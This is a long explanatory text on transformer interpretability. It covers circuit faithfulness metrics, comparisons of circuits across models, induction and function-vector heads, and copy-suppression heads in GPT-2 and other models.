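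Overlap treats all components as equally important. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit does the work. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, run the model on a clean prompt but replace everything that passes along edges outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. They define the score as

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the whole model's performance on the clean prompt, $b'$ its performance on the corrupted prompt, and $m$ the performance with only the circuit intact. The formula has the same shape as the one for activation patching above, but here the intervention covers the entire rest of the model.

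For the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", performance can be measured as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". Suppose the full model scores 0.6 on this prompt and −0.6 on the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit alone scores 0.42, its faithfulness is (0.42 + 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.6), or 85%. If it scores 0.72, its faithfulness is 110%. Faithfulness can exceed 100% when the parts left out of the circuit were lowering the full model's score.

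Scores above 100% matter for any search for anti-induction heads, because a method that selects only for good performance may discard these heads, which suppress tokens, and still produce a circuit with an excellent score. Hanna and colleagues suspected that one of their circuits had this flaw, even though they had ranked edges by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful, to avoid it.

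Their experiments on GPT-2 small also show why overlap cannot stand in for faithfulness. One circuit completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems", and another completes "Tirana, the capital of" with the country. The pair has a single component overlap figure, 0.58, but faithfulness depends on which circuit is run on the other's task. When Hanna and colleagues ran the category circuit on the capitals task, its faithfulness was 0.61, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains the difference.

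Faithfulness has its own weakness, because the score depends heavily on how one measures it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). An example of this task is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit's discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied details such as whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and whether to replace the ablated activations with an average or with values from another prompt. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

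A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing its result by the full model's. Suppose the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 1 on one prompt and 5 on another in the full model, and by 2 and 4 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 3 out of 3, or 100%. Dividing first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Averages can also hide large errors on individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues found many such errors.

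They argue that part of this variation is unavoidable because the ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation also destroys the information that the next word should be a name at all, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Mean ablation leaves that information in place and tests only the choice between names. Faithfulness scores for a base model and its fine-tuned version can therefore be compared only if they use the same prompts, ablation and formula.

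### Moving circuits and activations between models

A base model and its fine-tuned version allow a more direct test. The researcher keeps the components of the base model's circuit in the fine-tuned model, ablates everything else, and computes $F$ with the fine-tuned model's own values of $b$ and $b'$. A high score means that those components are enough for the task. The researcher should compare this score with the scores of random sets of the same size and of a circuit found in the fine-tuned model itself, which may do better. The fine-tuned model's circuit should also be tested in the base model, since a large circuit can score well in both models merely by including many components.

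A high score doesn't show whether each component still has the same function. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which tests this by running both models on the same prompt and replacing a component's output in one model with the matching component's output from the other. If the patched model performs as well as before, the two components probably write interchangeable information. If it performs better, that component accounts for some of the difference between the models. The method assumes that both models encode information in the residual stream in roughly the same way, which is plausible after fine-tuning but not for models trained separately.

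Sun and Toneva's test, which they call congruity, can compare unrelated models, and nobody has to describe either algorithm first. It generates variants of each model by altering components outside the relevant circuit. It then asks whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model, allowing for any linear transformation between them. If the two models use the same algorithm, the answer should be a coin toss. With two such comparisons in each of $n$ rounds, and $s$ the number of times the variant of the same model is closer, the score is

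$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If which variant is closer is random, $s \approx n$ and the score is near 1. If the variant of the same model is always closer, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. Pairs of different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a counting procedure scored 0.01, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity.

On IOI, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies that identified circuits by hand also found different ones in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why. Researchers also still have to find a circuit before using the method, which only saves them the work of interpreting it.

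### How much circuits vary within one model

These comparisons mean little unless we know how much two circuits from the same model would differ. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and tested whether the circuits were consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from example to example, and specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

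Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to that task. With one search method, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit belonged to the common circuit for the task. Yet removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific but much less consistent. The accuracy gap rose to 29.4 points, while the median share in common fell to 3.9%. A second search method showed the same pattern, with a gap of 5.4 points for whole components.

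Much of the overlap consists of general-purpose parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani point out that models may really use the same components for many purposes. Circuits for two different tasks in one model had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that the two search methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. An overlap of 0.5 between Llama 2 and Code Llama would therefore be poor evidence that fine-tuning had kept the mechanism for a particular task.

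Low overlap can also mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task. The input is five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. An induction head can do this. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed set, and ran each extraction three times.

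Circuits for rare words were larger in every model but the smallest, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, so the circuits looked specialised. But in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Rerunning the search on the same kind of words would have produced most of the difference between circuits.

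Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges found for only one band by adding them to a core common to all the conditions. These edges improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The researchers call the pattern "phantom specialization".

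One result seems to conflict with this. In the largest model, rare-word circuits reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while common-word circuits reached only 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the pattern did not recur when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly distinguished the two mechanisms, but they could still have missed differences within a component or between token positions.

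The study found another source of error in faithfulness scores. Many researchers keep all of a component's outputs if any of its edges is in the circuit. This raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

If a researcher extracts one circuit from Llama 2 with English prompts and another from Code Llama with Python prompts, the two circuits will differ even if fine-tuning changed nothing, because code and prose differ in their common tokens and in many other ways. A sound comparison uses the same prompts for both models and repeats the extraction several times in each.

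### Descriptions that fail on unfamiliar code

Using the same prompts is also risky, because an account that fits both models on those prompts may fail on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* illustrates the size of this problem with experiments on four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time, by reducing its keys and queries to their few most important dimensions, and checked how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original.

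Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which the models had never seen. The gap was small for spaces and keywords and larger for closing brackets and names already used in the function. For these repeated names, simplifying a single head that behaved like an induction head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

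These models are small, and the simplification is only one of several in use. But it worked worst on induction heads, which someone comparing Llama 2 and Code Llama would probably examine first. A simplified description of an induction head may work well on English but leave out dimensions that the head needs for code.

### Do separately trained models share a core?

A more ambitious proposal is to look for what every successful model has in common instead of comparing components. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, defines an algorithmic core as a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is sufficient and necessary for a task. The method looks for directions along which the activations vary between inputs and to which the output is sensitive. It then tests whether the core is sufficient by erasing everything else, and whether it is necessary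 by erasing only the core.

The clearest case uses three one-layer transformers, trained from different seeds on sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common. In each model, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional hidden state was enough for the task, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The three subspaces were nearly orthogonal to one another, so copying activations directly from one model to another would have failed. After a suitable linear transformation, however, the activations in these subspaces had a correlation of about 0.99.

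Schiffman also studied six language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In all six, a single direction in a late layer controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. In one example, reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated between families, with coefficients from 0.62 to 0.94.

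IOI was harder because a core at the last token could control the answer but wasn't necessary for it. Removing that core left the behaviour largely intact, so Schiffman had to combine it with a second core at the repeated name. The pair needed 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. A linear rule connecting the two cores in one model predicted on average 60% of the relevant change in a second model, compared with 77% for the second model's own rule.

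The interventions are good evidence that these directions matter, but whether they amount to a shared algorithm is more debatable. Any model that gets verbs right must represent whether the subject is singular or plural. In the four-symbol task, the next-symbol probabilities must add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely, and the core's size is also three. The models may therefore agree because the task requires them to represent the same things, and Schiffman suggests that cores could reflect the process that generated the data. In a further experiment on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), all the models learned to use rotations, but different ones, so whether they share an algorithm again depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

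Schiffman's result for IOI is also compatible with the different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, because two circuits can compute the same intermediate quantity with different heads. Pythia was not among the six models, however. Schiffman acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control don't fully account for a mechanism, and that the method needs a precise question about a particular task. Matching cores in Llama 2 and Code Llama for some task would be evidence that both models represent the same information, but the heads that produce it could still have changed.

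## Do induction heads carry over to large models?

The evidence that toy circuits also exist in large models is probably strongest for the induction head. Researchers have found heads that copy the same way in models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and others. It is less clear whether these heads are as important in a large model as in a two-layer one.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* presents the hypothesis that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic examined 34 transformers at many points in their training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. The smallest model had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

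### The phase change

A model usually predicts text better as it sees more of it. Olsson and colleagues used this improvement as their measure of in-context learning:

$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as $L_{500} - L_{50}$, where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the model's average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", had used the term to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Much of the later disagreement about induction heads comes from this difference in definition.

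In every model with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed nearly constant. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve has a visible bump there. The researchers called this the phase change. In a large model, it happens within about the first 2% of training.

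The models' predictions also changed as induction would suggest. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning could still appear together without one causing the other, so the researchers changed the architecture. One-layer models can't form ordinary induction heads, and they don't go through the phase change. With smeared keys, which let a single layer match on the preceding token, one-layer models did go through it, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence of a causal link in small models, but it provides little evidence about large ones because the researchers trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers.

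The ablations give more direct evidence. In small attention-only models, they traced almost all of the in-context learning score to induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the score, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better model. The researchers attribute the increase to damage to the model's ordinary predictions, which leaves more tokens for in-context learning to improve.

### How strong was the evidence?

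Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence as strong and causal for both claims. For small models with MLP layers, the evidence was causal for both, but strong for the first and only medium for the second. For large models, they rated it as medium for both, and the evidence for the second was purely correlational.

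The evidence was weaker for large models mainly because the researchers did not run ablations on their full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to test, and each test takes more compute. They also saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model during training, compared with 200 for each small one, so they could not tell precisely when the large models changed.

MLP layers cause another problem, because in-context learning can then depend on attention and MLP layers working together. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a test of this on eight small open models. Each had at least one head with an induction score between 0.87 and 0.98, where chance would give about 0.01. But removing the MLP block in the same layer as the top induction head damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the score on a copying task fell by 2.16 without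 the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven, since an MLP block is much bigger than one head, but it shows that induction heads don't copy on their own in these models.

Olsson and colleagues considered one rival explanation especially compelling. The phase change may be the point at which a model learns composition in general, meaning that later heads start to use the output of earlier ones. In that case, other composed heads may form at the same time as induction heads. Large models have many more heads, and so more possible combinations. Above some size, these other heads could together account for more in-context learning than induction heads do.

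The researchers extrapolated to large models anyway, mainly because they saw no break between small and large ones. The score after the phase change was about the same in a two-layer model as in the model with 13 billion parameters. They argued that if the mechanism changed with size, at least one of their measurements should have shown it. But their score may mostly detect copying and miss changes in anything else, a possibility that later experiments support.

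### Fuzzy matching

Some heads in the largest model did more than copy. Olsson and colleagues took heads that copied repeated random tokens and examined them on other text. One head, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in the earlier language that should come next in the translation. Another handled a made-up task of labelling word pairs, in which a month and an animal meant 0, a month and a fruit meant 1, a colour and an animal meant 2, and a colour and a fruit meant 3. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, often skipping lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to another type.

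The researchers described this as a fuzzy version of the same rule. Such a head finds an earlier token that resembles the current one, rather than an exact copy, and predicts something that resembles what followed it.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, traced a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They broke the residual stream down into features, which are directions that researchers can label with a recognisable concept. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The query at "gleam" contains a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line, and the key at the line break contains a feature for a line break after such a sound. The QK circuit therefore matches sounds instead of tokens, but the OV circuit still copies the line break, making another one more likely, as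 a literal induction head would.

The copying step may not carry over cleanly to every fuzzy head. The translation head in the 2022 study scored 0.20 on a test of copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process the translation head's output further.

The two-step structure of the toy circuit also appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". First, one group of heads copies to the position of "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". A second group then attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copies the name. Both steps use meaning as well as position or exact tokens. The first group matches first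 names with the titles before them, and the second searches for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" in the keys of the relevant heads. The model then produced generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on about 3–10% of the heads, probably because other heads compensated, and needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. A large group of heads is thus involved in a job that one head does in a two-layer model. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from a handful of prompts.

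### The same behaviour by pointer arithmetic

GPT-2 appears to have induction heads that find the same token as the toy circuit by a different mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. After "Ada Lovelace met Ada", the toy circuit finds "Lovelace" by looking for a token that follows "Ada", while pointer arithmetic uses positions. An earlier head attends from the second "Ada" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one to this position and attends to position 2, which is "Lovelace". The earlier head's output enters the induction head's query rather than its keys, so the two heads are connected by Q-composition instead of K-composition.

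GPT-2 can do this because it adds information about position to the residual stream. The Anthropic models in the study don't, and neither do Llama 2 and Code Llama, so they can't use the mechanism in this simple form. Both kinds of head would count as induction heads in a test based on repeated random tokens, even though their algorithms differ. To show that two models share the algorithm, a researcher has to trace the earlier head as well.

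### Copying tokens and copying words

A circuit that copies one token at a time doesn't easily explain translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues, whose ablations made models paraphrase text instead of repeating it, explain translation with a second kind of induction head. In addition to token induction heads, which copy the next token, they describe concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

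To find the concept heads, they used multi-token words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output from just before the second occurrence of such a word and patched it into a prompt where the word had not occurred before. They then measured the probability of the word's second token, one step further on. A head that raises this probability likely carries information about the whole word. When they repeated the test with random tokens, the largest effects were at least three times smaller, which suggests that the heads don't carry arbitrary runs of tokens equally well.

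The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window", the first piece of the word, and its concept heads attend to "ane", the last piece.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated one kind of head at a time while the model repeated, translated or otherwise converted lists of ten words. Without its concept heads, Llama 2 became much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy exactly. Without its token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, because either kind of head is enough for that. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, another open model, gave similar results. In Pythia, the effect of removing token heads was less clear.

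The researchers removed 32 of Llama 3's token heads and gave it a short Python loop to copy. The model instead wrote a list comprehension that did the same job. A code model needs the token route for text that must match exactly, such as variable names. Llama 2, from which Code Llama was fine-tuned, has both routes, so a search for only one kind of induction head in Code Llama would miss any changes to the other.

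### Exact copying in newer open models

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of each possible next word. On average over 5,000 orderings, the word that had followed the repeated word was clearly the most probable in five of the eight versions. The base version of Mistral tended to repeat the word itself, and both versions of Llama showed only a slight preference for the word that had followed it.

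Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores sharply reduced the preference and almost eliminated it in some models. In instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability of the following word fell from 0.42% with one induction head removed to 0.02% with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads usually raised this probability, so some other heads may suppress copying.

Llama may still have the circuit despite its weak response. In a second experiment, the prompt contained examples of 14-letter lists followed by exact copies, and the model had to copy a new list. Removing induction heads harmed Llama's and Qwen's performance more than removing random heads did. Mistral and Gemma did not learn this task reliably enough to test. However, most heads within a model had similar induction scores. This weakens the evidence because the division between induction heads and other heads is less sharp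 than in the earlier studies.

### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

A model that answers "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" can't be copying the answer, since "Cairo" is nowhere in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed that in such tasks, certain heads, now known as function-vector heads, write a vector that represents the task, such as "give the capital". Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without any examples. In GPT-J, some of the heads with the largest effect were also induction heads. Others attended to the example answers in the same way but did not behave like induction heads on random tokens.

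Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models, from 70 million parameters to 7 billion (Llama 2). To score each head as a function-vector head, they averaged its output over prompts with correct examples of a task, patched that average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

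The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by at most about 15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so ablating one group can easily damage the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second set of ablations, removing induction heads but sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa.

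In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way harmed few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it badly. Both tests left heads with both roles in place. Those heads might contribute through copying, which the first test would miss, but the second test shows that function-vector heads matter even when heads with both roles are not removed. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally, and the gap grew with model size.

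Yin and Steinhardt got the opposite result when they used the score from the 2022 study. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered that score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Both sets of findings can be correct, because induction heads help a model predict the later parts of a long text, where words and phrases often recur, while function-vector heads help it infer a task from examples. Llama 2 had unusually low function-vector scores, possibly because of its architecture, so the general pattern may not apply to it.

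Induction heads could still be a necessary step toward function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many heads had high induction scores before they became function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one.

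### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by changing what a model learns. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For the second, called HAPAX, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, that is, every token that completed a pair already seen in the context. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. For a third model, used as a control, they ignored the loss on the same share of tokens, chosen at random.

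After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the control with 93.5%, and HAPAX with 13.3%. At some point during training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 80%, compared with one in HAPAX.

HAPAX nevertheless learned tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a capital, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples containing the right answer, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's success had apparently come from copying. Function-vector heads also formed in HAPAX and remained important, so they don't need to develop from a large set of strong induction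 heads.

The experiment also helps explain the phase change. The 2022 score did not rise suddenly for HAPAX. It did for the ordinary model, but not when the researchers computed it only at positions where copying could not help. The sudden improvement therefore happens when a model learns to copy, and the rest of in-context learning develops without such a jump.

HAPAX could still copy to some extent, so the experiment can't rule out that a little induction is necessary. The accuracies are low, and most of the results come from a single training run, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

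### The same data, different reliance on induction

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division of labour in three models they trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was a standard transformer with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, and the third applied one of its blocks twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the 2022 score more.

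When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four-layer network. Training had copied an early solution through the model instead of replacing it. The looped model also shows the flaw in the score, since it improved more over a text than the standard model but had a higher loss throughout.

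Large models therefore use the same copying rule as toy models, usually with fuzzier matching and many more heads, though GPT-2 implements it through a different mechanism. The broader claim, that induction heads explain most in-context learning, holds for small attention-only models but not for few-shot learning in large ones. Finding the same token induction heads in Llama 2 and Code Llama would be evidence that fine-tuning preserved exact copying, but it could still have changed how the models infer a task from examples.

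## Do large models contain anti-induction heads?

Some large models contain heads that lower the probability of earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the paper that introduced smeared keys, reports a few in Anthropic's models with more than 16 layers, which have 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. These heads find the token an induction head would find and then lower its logit. The paper calls them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and lists them among its unexplained curiosities. The experimenter behind the tiny models later wrote that the suppressing circuits in those models do not exist in standard transformers, meaning models that train once through a large body of text. As a claim about heads that lower the probability of earlier tokens, this is wrong.

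After "Ada Lovelace met Ada", these heads attend to "Lovelace" and make it less likely, while the tiny models' heads attend to the last few letters, whatever those are. Suppressing "Lovelace" seems odd, because it is probably the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a detailed study of one head in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

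### One head in GPT-2, step by step

The head is L10H7, meaning head 7 of layer 10. Both numbers count from zero, so layer 10 is the second-to-last layer. McDougall and colleagues call the head's main job copy suppression. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works as follows.

1. Earlier layers copy a token. Words that have appeared once in a text are more likely to appear again, so by layer 10 the residual stream at "and" already favours "love" as the next word.
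2. L10H7 forms its query from this prediction. The key at the earlier "love" matches it, so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

For example, suppose "love" has a logit of 4 before L10H7 acts, "war" has a logit of 3, and all other words have negligible probability. The probability of "war" is then 27%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probability of "war" rises to 73%, and if "war" is the next word, the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.31 nats. If the next word were "love", the head would raise the loss by the same amount.

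Such mistakes are common. On ordinary web text, L10H7 worsens GPT-2 small's predictions almost as often as it improves them. It helps slightly on average. Removing its direct effect on the logits raises the model's average loss by about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.03.

### How much of the head does this explain?

McDougall and colleagues first looked at the predictions that L10H7 improved most. In 80% of the cases they sampled, the model was already predicting a token from the context, the head attended to that token, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

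They then tested the weights, much as Elhage and colleagues had done for copying. GPT-2's first MLP layer changes the token embeddings considerably, so they used its output in place of the raw embeddings:

$$W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix. Each diagonal entry measures how much attending to a token changes that token's logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, this entry was among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which a model has little reason to copy just because they appeared earlier.

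The test of the QK circuit used a predicted token as the query and a token in the context as the key. In 95.72% of cases, the best match for a predicted token was the same token in the context. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one. This suggests that the head responds to predictions and isn't simply matching similar vectors, which could happen because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

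The weights do not show how much of the head's work on real text is copy suppression. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They scored the result as

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

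$D_{\text{removed}}$ measures how much the model's predictions change when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect, and $D_{\text{kept}}$ measures how much they change when the ablation removes everything except copy suppression. The score was 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the predictions that depended most on the head.

This is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function, but the exact percentage is less certain. The same test gave scores above 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, most of which do not mainly suppress tokens. When the researchers instead measured the absolute change in loss on each prediction, copy suppression explained only 45%. An earlier version of the paper, *Copy Suppression* (2023), mentions a more destructive test that recovered 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after an adjustment. The researchers also say they cannot specify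 exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a token.

L10H7 also affects calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most heads make GPT-2 small more confident, but L10H7 spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts their own measurement and is probably a slip.

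### Why the head looked harmful

Before this study, researchers knew L10H7 as a "negative" head because it made the right answer less likely on narrow tasks. One was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the right name appears once in the prompt and the wrong name twice. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the prompt, so the model predicts it. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to the name and lowers its logit, though not enough to change the answer.

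Anti-induction has a similar explanation. On repeated random tokens, a copy-suppression head makes the token that the induction heads predict less likely. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads that suppressed the right answer on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. A head that seems specialised for one of these tasks may therefore be applying a general rule. The correlation does not prove, however, that every such head works like L10H7.

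Whether copy-suppression heads help or hurt performance on IOI depends on the model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that these heads help in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. By the time the heads act, both names are already likely, and the heads lower the probability of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

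Copy suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret. Removing the name movers leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, so its harmful effect shrinks and the damage looks smaller than it should. In this experiment on GPT-2 small, L10H7 and a second negative head accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components, and backup heads also contributed.

### Copying first, suppression later

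McDougall and colleagues did not know why such heads form. They suggested that the heads might reduce overconfidence or correct naive copying by earlier layers. They also considered that the heads might counteract a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which makes the direct path predict that the current token will repeat. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

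One test they proposed was to check whether suppression develops alongside copying during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) later studied this in *Copying Before Suppression*, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For a period early in training, all three models give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on IOI. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time.

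Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this error to heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the preference for the wrong name weakened. The head that later suppresses the repeated name most was almost inactive at this stage. It placed less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of that name, compared with 85% a thousand steps later.

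They also replaced only this head's weights in the early model with its fully trained weights. Accuracy rose to 68.7%, and it reached 89.3% and 81.0% when they did the same in the two larger models. This supports the idea that suppression corrects earlier copying, at least in these models. It does not show that copying causes suppression to develop, because the training data could produce the same order. Dahiya and Blondin note that testing this would require changing the data or intervening during training.

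### How the tiny models differ from GPT-2

The tiny models and GPT-2 both lower the logits of tokens that appeared earlier in the context, but in different circumstances. The one-layer model with smeared keys suppresses letters simply because they are recent. GPT-2's head L10H7 can suppress a word from much further back, and mostly doesn't suppress recent words unless the model is already predicting them.

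The OV circuits are alike, since both lower the logit of the token the head attends to, but the QK circuits differ. L10H7's query depends on a prediction from earlier layers. A one-layer model has no earlier layers, so the tiny model's heads have to rely on position and the current letter. The second layer of the two-layer model could in principle respond to predictions from the first, but the experimenter doesn't describe it doing so.

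In the tiny models, the direct path suppresses the current letter, but GPT-2's direct path can't do this for tokens in general. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so $W_U = W_E^T$ and, ignoring layer normalisation, the direct path is $W_E^T W_E$. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues or diagonal entries, so no token can lower its own logit through the direct path. GPT-2 has to suppress repeats elsewhere in the network.

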